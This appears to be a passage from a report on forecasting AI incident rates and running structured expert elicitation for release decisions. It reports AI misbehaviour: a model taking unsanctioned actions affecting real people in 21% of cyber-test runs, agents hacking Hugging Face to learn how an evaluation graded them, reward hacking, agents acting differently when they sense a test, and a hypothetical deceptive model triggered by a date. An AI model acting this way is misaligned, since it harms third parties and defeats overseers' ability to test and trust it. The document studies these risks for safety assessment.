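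*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that such a prior does not represent what the assessor believes, and that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. Researchers have therefore worked out the worst case for several claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes some of these. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) calculated the lowest probability that a system will get through its next m uses without failing. Zhao and colleagues (2015) also took into account some confidence that the system has no faults.

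Partial confidence that a model can't fail supports only short forecasts. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a model can't fail and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it can. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 10,000 sessions will be clean is at least 83%. For the next million sessions, that minimum falls to 52%, barely above the original 50%. Few people would claim that a language model has no faults, but an assessor might defend a narrower claim, such as that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a particular weapon.

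The rule of three also requires independent tests, but prompts written by one team are often variations on a few ideas. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the clean record provides only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The upper limit is then 3% instead of 0.03%. Both 2022 papers extend the conservative method to tests that may be correlated.

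### From observed behaviour to rarer behaviour

A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone sent the same request a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to get more information from tests that found no failures. For each prompt, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

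Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of prompts increased tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%.

The general assumption is that −log p, where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability, falls as a power of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test set.

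To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful instruction. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give a developer false confidence.

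The average forecasting error for the worst prompt was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would contain the harmful instruction. The average error of those forecasts, made from 1,000 prompts, was equivalent to a factor of 20. Errors this large could put a model on the wrong side of a risk threshold, although the forecasts may still show which behaviours deserve more testing.

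The largest deployment in these experiments was only about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their data can't confirm that a line fitted to ten points stays straight at that scale.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes using a network's internal workings to estimate the probability of failures so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time independently of the rest, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. Real features may well not be independent. In the centre's experiments, the approach had not outperformed importance sampling, in which analysts oversample dangerous inputs and then correct for the oversampling. *Low probability estimation*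 (Hilton, 2025) describes later tests on language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards.

### Rare failures that carry much of the cost

An incident rate counts every incident above the severity threshold equally, even if one costs a thousand times as much as another. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer and Meinke looked at the estimated cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%.

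Two curves fit these costs well. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a given cost shrinks by the same factor each time the cost doubles, so very large losses remain possible. A cutoff Pareto behaves similarly up to a point, beyond which the chance falls much faster. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the Pareto. If a developer defines a serious incident as a loss of more than $100,000, the cutoff Pareto implies practically none in 254 million sessions, while the Pareto implies more than one.

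More sessions would help to decide between the curves, and so would knowing what the agents can do. An agent that can't make payments and works only on a copy of a database can cause only limited damage, which may not be true of an agent with access to live systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that developers can forecast their tail risk.

Scheurer and Meinke warn that total harm can grow while misbehaviour becomes rarer, because tests and training mostly remove common, minor failures. Trout and colleagues see signs of this in insurance, where the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. They cite a lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A developer that reports only a falling incident rate could miss an increase in total harm.

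### When test use differs from real use

Even a very large test set can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Researchers have often worried about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, which would make test results too reassuring.

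The gap was largest for models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct its test results with one fixed factor, because the error depends on how each model interprets each test.

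Tasks in tests also differ from those in real use. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used coding agents, and studied the third that contained at least three messages from the user. The engineers moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and rewriting, which is a much wider mix than in benchmarks built from reported software issues. Three public collections of long sessions had markedly different patterns, so no single mix is realistic for every product. In a pilot on 700 benchmark tasks, splitting each task into steps roughly doubled the agent's cost without a stable change in its success rate. A test session and a real session may therefore be different units of exposure, even when the task is the same.

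Tests before release cannot sample some of the conditions that arise after it. Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A million clean tests in 2026 would provide no evidence about how it behaves from 2032.

### Updating the rate after release

Real use removes many of these problems, and the two-level model gives a simple rule for learning from it. Suppose a panel holds a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, and n incidents occur in t years. Multiplying the gamma curve by the Poisson probability of n incidents gives a curve proportional to λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−λ(1/b+t)). This is another gamma, and its mean is

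(a + n) / (1/b + t)

The panel's original opinion thus has the same weight as *a* earlier incidents in 1/*b* years of use. For panel B, which began with a mean of 0.5 incidents per year but was very uncertain, that is a quarter of an incident in half a year, so one year of actual use outweighs it. If that year has no incidents, the panel's mean falls to 0.25/1.5, or 0.17. One incident would raise it to 0.83, and five would raise it to 3.5.

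Panel A was certain of its rate, so its mean stays at 0.5 whatever happens, even after five incidents in one year, which the panel gave a 0.02% chance. In practice the panel would probably admit that it had been wrong, but the formula does not allow for that. Experts who want evidence to change their forecast have to give other rates some probability from the start.

The rule assumes that the company hears about every incident. If it detects each incident with the same probability d, then t in the formula becomes d × t. A year without reports then lowers panel B's mean only to 0.25 if d is 0.5, and only to 0.42 if d is 0.1. Delay has a similar effect. If every incident takes six months to come to light, a first year without reports provides only six months of evidence.

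A company can't tell from the number of reports how many incidents it missed. Ten reports could come from ten incidents, all detected, or from a hundred, most of them missed. Comparing two separate sources can help it estimate the total. Suppose monitoring finds 30 incidents, users report 20, and 10 appear in both lists. Monitoring caught half of the incidents that users reported, so if the sources are independent, it probably caught about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 60, compared with 40 in the two lists combined. Independence is doubtful, though, because dramatic incidents are more likely to appear in both lists. If so, the true total would be higher than 60.

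### Why public counts are not rates

A company can at least compare its incident reports with its own usage records. Outsiders often have only public databases, where the number of incidents depends on how widely people use AI, how long reports take to arrive and how much attention journalists pay. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested the reliability of one such database, the voluntary AI Incident Database, by comparing it with the reports California requires on self-driving cars. This was the only field where they had an independent check.

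They adapted a method for tracking epidemics, which divides the history of a type of incident into phases. The phases they inferred from the voluntary database agreed with those from the mandatory reports hardly more often than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Experts who read the same data found changes of phase that the statistical analysis had not detected. This is one comparison in one field, and it concerns phases instead of rates, but it suggests that public counts may be a poor guide to trends.

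For deepfakes, where no mandatory reports exist, the researchers found one lasting rise, beginning in March 2022. Without a second source, it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects more harm rather than more reporting.

Better classification helps, but it can't account for incidents that nobody reported. The AI Incident Tracker, hosted by MIT, uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the same database across 13 kinds of harm. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, but that voluntary reporting inevitably brings some sampling bias.

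METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, keeps a more specialised list of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases, 25 of which involved both deception and an agent exceeding its authority. These cases are useful evidence of what agents can do, but the list doesn't include the total number of sessions, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

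Governments could improve the data by requiring reports of both incidents and near misses. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for such reporting.

### The 2026 disclosures

Developers disclosed much more about their models' misbehaviour in 2026, but few of the cases have a known denominator. One that does is from AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

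The 21% rate comes from very unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. To turn 21% into a forecast for ordinary users, someone would have to judge how often those users set similar tasks and how many of the actions the safeguards would stop.

The counts in other disclosures depend on what the company chose to investigate or publish. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, noted that most had no known real-world harm and asked about the rest. Both counts can be correct,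 because a published report is not the same as an episode under investigation.

In July, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and an analyst could count this as one incident or hundreds. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe hundreds of agents gaining internet access and hacking the company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents had been communicating and collaborating, so treating them as hundreds of independent events would be a mistake. Modeling the event as one attack with a random number of agents fits the facts better.

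These agents were also running inside the company, in an environment that was supposed to be secure, so the relevant exposure is internal testing. Dividing the incidents by the number of public users would give a meaningless rate.

Outside reviewers have had limited ways to check companies' figures. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. They expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

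### A forecast compared with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues directly compare estimates of how often a new model would misbehave with how often it did after release. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed its last response from each and had the new model write a replacement. They used the same automated grader to count misbehaviour in the replacements and, after release, in real conversations with the new model.

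The main study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also studied earlier models retrospectively, and across 60 comparisons the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

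That correlation arises partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the simple guess that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation beat this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed most, beating the guess in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The last model's rate is therefore a good starting point for a forecast, but it is least reliable when the new model behaves differently, which is when a warning matters most.

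The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its training scores it instead of doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the simulation using conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so changes in what users asked were not the main problem. The simulated environment also differed from the real one, particularly in how tools worked. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

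Outsiders can attempt something similar with public collections of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine this possibility in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative.

The study covers fairly common behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It leaves out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, some of which may carry greater risks. Its 1.3 million conversations are too few to reliably detect the rarest incidents. If one conversation in 10 million led to a serious incident, there would be an 88% chance that the sample contained none. The grader counts bad responses, so someone still has to estimate how often they lead to actual harm.

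## How experts are asked for a distribution

A company can ask a panel of experts for figures that its tests and incident records don't supply, such as how often a bad response leads to a death. Small differences in how it asks can change the answer, so the company needs a protocol that fixes the steps in advance.

One protocol for eliciting expert estimates is IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes how to run it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI, mainly to estimate how much language models add to the damage from cyberattacks.

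### Choosing the experts

Hemming and colleagues report that experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is a better predictor, but organisers rarely have that information. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend inviting 10 to 20 people who understand the question and differ in specialism, age and background. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, give the usual advice as four to ten. With fewer than five experts, one unusual answer can shift the average a lot, and beyond 12 each extra person adds little. A panel for an AI release might include a security engineer, a fraud investigator, a doctor and a professional forecaster.

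The people who know a new model best usually work for the company that wants to release it. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes a consent form on which experts disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure warns readers of a possible bias but doesn't remove it. The nuclear industry's process for assessing earthquake hazards goes further by having some people supply data, others argue for a particular model, and a third group weigh what they have heard. A developer could similarly have its staff present the test results and answer questions while outsiders make the estimates.

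Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparing an elicitation and another two to six weeks for running it. A company planning a January release may have to start the previous summer, before it has finished the model.

### Sharing evidence and dividing up the rate

The panel needs evidence, but its estimates can shift towards numbers in that evidence, an effect called anchoring. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking roughly 180 people on his courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had declared themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. On average, those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions.

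Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background material until the experts have made their first estimates. Murray and colleagues provide it from the start, which probably suits an AI release better, because the most important evidence is often confidential test results, and an expert who hasn't seen them can't say much about the model being released. The organisers can still hold back other people's forecasts of the incident rate.

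It often helps to divide the rate into parts. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues ask separately about the number of people or groups who might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that follows. The first three multiply to give an incident rate:

rate = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt

If 200 groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.02% chance of success, the rate is 0.2 incidents a year. For accidental harm, the calculation uses the number of sessions instead of the numbers of attackers and attempts.

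Experts can compare each part with different evidence, such as police records for the number of groups and safeguard tests for the chance of success. But the parts may not be independent. Suppose the panel is 80% confident that each of the three figures is right to within a factor of four. The 80% interval for the rate runs from about 0.02 to 2.2 if the errors are independent, and from 0.003 to 13 if the three figures always err in the same direction. The figures could well err together, since an attack that succeeds more often will attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out of their calculations for simplicity. However, they keep each expert's answers together in the simulation, so someone who is pessimistic about every part contributes some very high rates.

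Dividing the rate further has drawbacks. Experts who estimate a narrow step may each imagine a different kind of attack, and the product of their answers may describe no attack that could happen. A general question lets them allow for attack routes that nobody has listed. Further division also quickly increases the number of questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions a day in face-to-face sessions, and Murray and colleagues found that one risk model could take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

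Some of the figures given to a panel come from the organisers, and experts may accept them without question. To test this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. In all three cases, the expert's comments favoured moving the value back towards the original. But the expert called one probability, which the researchers had raised from 50% to 85%, only "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, so a reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted it.

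### Asking for the rate instead of the count

An expert's answer to "How many serious incidents will the model cause next year?" mixes chance with uncertainty about the rate. An expert who is certain that the rate is two a year should still answer with a range, because about 95% of years at that rate have between zero and four incidents. An analyst who mistakes this range for uncertainty about the rate, and then adds chance in the two-level model, counts chance twice and gets a forecast variance of about four instead of two.

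Asking for an incident count works even less well when incidents are rare. The most likely count is zero at both 0.2 and 0.02 incidents a year, so two experts whose rates differ by a factor of ten may give the same answer. Hanea and Nane describe a related problem with small whole numbers. An expert who expects one diseased reef out of ten cannot give a 5% quantile below zero, but a quantile of zero, taken literally, leaves a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs.

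A better question is: "If the same year could happen many times over, what would the yearly average be?" Luck evens out over the imagined years, so the width of the expert's range reflects only what the expert doesn't know. The organisers must say what stays the same in those years. If the model, the safeguards and the amount of use are fixed but the number of skilled attackers can vary, the expert should average over that number too. As a check, the organisers can also ask for next year's incident count. An expert who gives the same range for both has probably not separated luck from lack of knowledge.

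Questions for a release might read as follows:

1. The company releases the model on 1 January, only through its own service and with the misuse filter on. Customers use it for 100 million sessions by 31 December. Imagine many such years, differing only by chance. On average, in how many incidents a year would the model contribute to somebody's death?
2. Now imagine that in every one of those years somebody publishes a way around the filter on 1 March, and the company takes 30 days to fix it. What would the yearly average be?
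3. Out of 100 models released with a filter like this one, for how many would somebody publish a way around it within a year?
4. If customers had run the same sessions on the company's previous model instead, what would the yearly average have been?

The second question is conditional on a safeguard failing. Suppose the panel expects a mean of three incidents a year if the safeguard fails and 0.1 if it doesn't, and puts the chance of failure at 10%. The overall mean is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.39 incidents a year, and more than three quarters of that comes from the case where the safeguard fails. This shows the board that faster repairs may be worth more than further model training.

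The third question is about 100 models because Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies where possible. An expert can give a range for an unknown frequency, and the ends of that range have a clear meaning as quantiles. For an event that can happen only once, Hanea and colleagues would still ask for a range, to make the expert think harder, but would use only the best estimate in the calculation.

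### Two rounds of private estimates

Before the real questions, the experts try practice questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. This gets them used to giving ranges. Hemming and colleagues suggest topics such as the weather or stock prices, and Hanea and colleagues think it prudent to include some questions from the experts' own field too.

Each expert then answers alone, without talking to other members of the panel. IDEA asks four questions about every quantity, which for an incident rate would be:

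1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value of the rate?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true rate lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the limits first because starting with a best guess would anchor them and make the range too narrow. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage limits that are too wide to be useful. The confidence can't go below 50%, because that would mean the expert thought the truth more likely to lie outside the range than inside it. Hemming and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which letting experts choose their own confidence level reduced overconfidence.

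The analyst then shows everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Useful questions include what could make the rate much higher and whether everyone understands "contribute to" the same way. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the analyst uses only these second answers.

Hemming and colleagues asked a group of experts to estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's guess was so high that the average was 10.16. Three people changed their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. A median would have been safer than an average in the first round, which is why Murray and colleagues use medians at that stage.

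### From four answers to a curve

Suppose an expert gives a lowest rate of 0.02 incidents a year, a highest rate of 2 and a best guess of 0.2, and is 80% confident that the true rate lies between the lowest and highest. The two-level model needs a complete distribution, but Hemming and colleagues designed the basic form of IDEA to obtain only a best guess and limits. They note that there is not yet a standard method for fitting a distribution to these values. The analyst therefore has to decide how to divide the remaining 20% of the probability between rates below and above the expert's range, and whether to treat the best guess as a median, a mean or a mode (the peak of the curve).

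One option is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If the median is 0.2 and 10% of the probability lies beyond each limit, a lognormal fits the answers exactly, because both limits are a factor of ten from the median. On a bell curve, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 10 / 1.28, or about 1.8. The mean is 0.2 × e^(σ²/2), or about 1.0.

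Another option is a PERT distribution, a bounded curve first used to estimate how long tasks in a project will take. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × mode + highest) / 6

If the curve ends at the expert's limits, this gives (0.02 + 0.8 + 2) / 6, or 0.47.

| | Lognormal | PERT ending at the stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean rate | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 2 a year | 10% | 0% |
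| Chance of five or more incidents in the first year | 5% | 0.1% |

The means differ by a factor of two, but the chances of a very bad year differ by a factor of about 50. The differences come from the tail above two incidents a year, which contributes 0.7 of the lognormal's mean of 1.0. The expert never said whether "more than two" meant three or thirty. The lognormal gives a 1.5% chance to rates above ten a year, and cutting those off would reduce its mean to 0.66.

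The PERT curve has the opposite fault, because it assigns no probability to rates above two even though the expert's 80% confidence implies they are possible. Murray and colleagues use PERT for quantities with no natural upper limit, but they avoid this fault by adjusting the ends of the curve to fit the stated confidence. A PERT curve from zero to 4.9, with its peak at 0.2, puts 10% of the probability above two and has a mean of 0.95. The fit is still imperfect, because only 1% of the probability lies below 0.02.

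Hemming and colleagues use another shortcut that understates the tail. They convert all the experts' ranges to the same confidence level by stretching or shrinking each one proportionally. Converting this expert's 80% range to 90% raises the upper limit from 2 to 2.2, whereas the lognormal would put it at 3.8. They intend the conversion mainly for the discussion, where experts can correct it, so an analyst should not treat the stretched limit as a measurement of the tail.

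The stated confidence may also be unreliable. O'Hagan asked people on a course to estimate how long a taxi would take to reach Heathrow Airport. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others for a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people often choose a limit that feels safe without attaching a precise probability to it. If the expert on incident rates would have given the same limits at 98% confidence, the lognormal mean would be 0.33 instead of 1.0.

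The analyst should therefore show the expert what the fitted curve implies. The lognormal implies an average of one incident a year, five times the best guess, and a 1% chance of more than 13 a year. The expert might accept this, or might object that the company would withdraw the model after the third incident. The question didn't say whether the company could do that, so the analyst can clarify it and ask again, or ask directly how likely a rate above ten is. The tail will then reflect the expert's guess rather than the analyst's choice of curve.

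### What other protocols ask

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares IDEA with several alternatives used in healthcare. Two of these, SHELF and the classical model, are also common in other fields. The nuclear industry has its own process, SSHAC.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make private judgements and then agree on a single distribution as a group. An outline of a talk by O'Hagan (2023), *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, lists three ways to obtain the private judgements. Experts can divide the possible values into three equally likely ranges, divide them into four, or use the "roulette" method, in which they place chips in a row of bins. The bins need to be chosen carefully because people tend to spread their chips too evenly. When O'Hagan asked a small group how many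 medals China would win at the next Olympics, they gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% as a single category and 10.4% when he split it in two.

After a discussion, the SHELF group gives probabilities for particular ranges. If its members still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This lets experts accept the group's distribution without giving up their own, different opinions. According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent session by following the documentation, but Soares and colleagues think that using the impartial observer requires an experienced facilitator.

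The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft, scores the experts before combining their answers. The experts normally give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, including seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in the same format as the real questions and preferably from the same field. A developer could base seed questions on unpublished figures for how often its earlier models misbehaved, but not on AI disasters that have never happened. Researchers don't yet know how well skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

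An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands. For a perfectly calibrated expert, whose stated confidence matches how often the truth falls where the expert said it would, the bands should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. The calibration score compares these shares, p, with the shares s that the expert achieved on M seed questions, using the statistic

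2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum covers the four bands. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers to ten questions scores 0.83, while an overconfident expert whose bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

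An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. This is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a small part of the range under consideration. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

SSHAC, the earthquake method that the National Academies panel reviewed, is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it in the 1990s. Its four levels range from a small team reading the literature to a large panel of evaluators. At the higher levels, experts attend workshops on the data, hear supporters defend rival models, and then see what their own judgements imply for the hazard. They assign weights to whole models as well as probabilities to numbers. Independent reviewers follow the work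 as it happens. The result should represent the range of technically defensible views among informed specialists.

| Protocol | What experts provide | How it combines the answers |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Lowest, highest, best guess and confidence, in two private rounds | Usually a simple average of the second-round figures |
| SHELF | Private ranges or chips, then group probabilities | The group agrees on one distribution |
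| Classical model | Three quantiles, for real and seed questions | An average of distributions, weighted by scores |
| SSHAC | Weights for competing models and distributions for their parameters | Evaluators or an integrator build one distribution for the field |

In their healthcare advice, Soares and colleagues suggest that a consensus method such as SHELF may suit subjects with little evidence, because experts can learn from each other. They also warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow, and advise against it when the purpose is to decide on further research. Both recommendations apply to releasing a new AI model, because there is little evidence and the decision includes whether to test further. IDEA is a reasonable compromise because it allows discussion without requiring agreement. No large experiment has compared these protocols directly, although researchers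 have tested some of their parts.

### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose two experts still disagree widely after the discussion. A security engineer's median is 0.2 incidents a year, with an 80% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. A fraud investigator's median is 4 incidents a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 8. Both distributions are lognormal.

Averaging probabilities means averaging the chances the two experts give to each outcome. The investigator gives a 34% chance that the rate exceeds five a year and the engineer gives almost none, so the combined chance is 17%. Averaging quantiles means averaging the experts' medians, their 10% quantiles, and so on. The combined median is then 2.1 a year.

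| Method | 80% interval | Mean rate | Chance that the rate is below 0.5 | Chance that it is above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.13 to 6.3 | 2.4 | 48% | 17% |
| Average of quantiles | 1.05 to 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Probabilities weighted 68 to 32 for the engineer | 0.11 to 5.2 | 1.6 | 65% | 11% |

The two simple averages have the same mean, but averaging quantiles hides the disagreement and produces a confident forecast of about two incidents a year, a rate both experts consider unlikely. Averaging quantiles might be reasonable if the experts had seen the same evidence and differed only through careless estimation. But if the engineer believes the filter will hold and the investigator believes it won't, one of them is probably close to the truth. Averaging probabilities is the safer default for a safety case because it keeps both possibilities open. Murray and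 colleagues average their experts' probabilities with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues prefer to average quantiles because it is simple and requires no fitted curves, but they acknowledge evidence against it from checks on past panels.

Performance weighting can widen or narrow the combined forecast, depending on which expert gets more weight. The 68 to 32 split in the table would follow if the two experts were equally informative and had calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39. If the investigator scored 0.002 and fell below the cutoff, the combined forecast would be the engineer's alone, and the board would see no sign that the experts had disagreed. That forecast would have a mean of 0.23 and almost no chance of more than five incidents a year.

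Small differences in score can also affect experts' weights too much. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts gave identical ranges for ten seed questions, and one also gave four medians that were exactly right. The scoring rule counts an exact hit as falling in the band below the median, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane regard both as well calibrated and advise against reading much into such a gap. Yet if their information scores were equal, the expert with the four exact medians would get less than half the other's weight.

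O'Hagan's more basic objection to all mathematical averages is that the result is nobody's opinion. He also cites a proof that no fixed formula can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements. But he concedes that a consensus may also be a compromise that nobody in the group believes. A board can use a distribution that is no particular person's opinion, but it needs to know whether its decision would change under another reasonable method. The analyst can find out by running several.

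### Keeping the reasons

Organisers should record more than the experts' reasons. Hemming and colleagues advise them to document every step, ask the panel to approve the final result, and publish each expert's second-round estimate beside the combined one. Code names can protect the experts' identities, but the organisers still need to report any conflicts of interest.

Companies don't always document how they elicit expert estimates. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for. Twenty-three used some form of expert elicitation, but only four of the assessments gave specific details of the method. An AI developer that keeps similarly poor records will find it hard to learn from an incident. If the record shows, for example, that the panel expected 200 groups of attackers and a 0.02% chance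 of success, the developer can check which figure was wrong and ask the panel to revise it.

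## Expert panels that have estimated AI incident rates

Several published panels come close to answering the board's question. Most estimated how much AI could add to crime or terrorism worldwide, assuming attackers can use a model without its safeguards. A safety case needs the incident rate for one model with its developer's planned safeguards in place. The panels still show how experts handle such questions and how much of their uncertainty the published figures include.

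### One benchmark and one step of an attack

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but benchmark scores don't measure rates of harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot by the research group SaferAI, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate rates of harm from benchmark scores. SaferAI later published the adaptation of IDEA to AI risk.

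The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. In the scenario, criminals send a tailored email to trick their way into a large American company, install malicious software and use it to steal data or money. The panel considered only the creation and installation of the software, and assumed that the email had worked and that the criminals had full access to the AI model. In a separate study, professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

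The experts saw five puzzles in order of difficulty. The fastest team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to make a private estimate, discuss it with the group and revise it.

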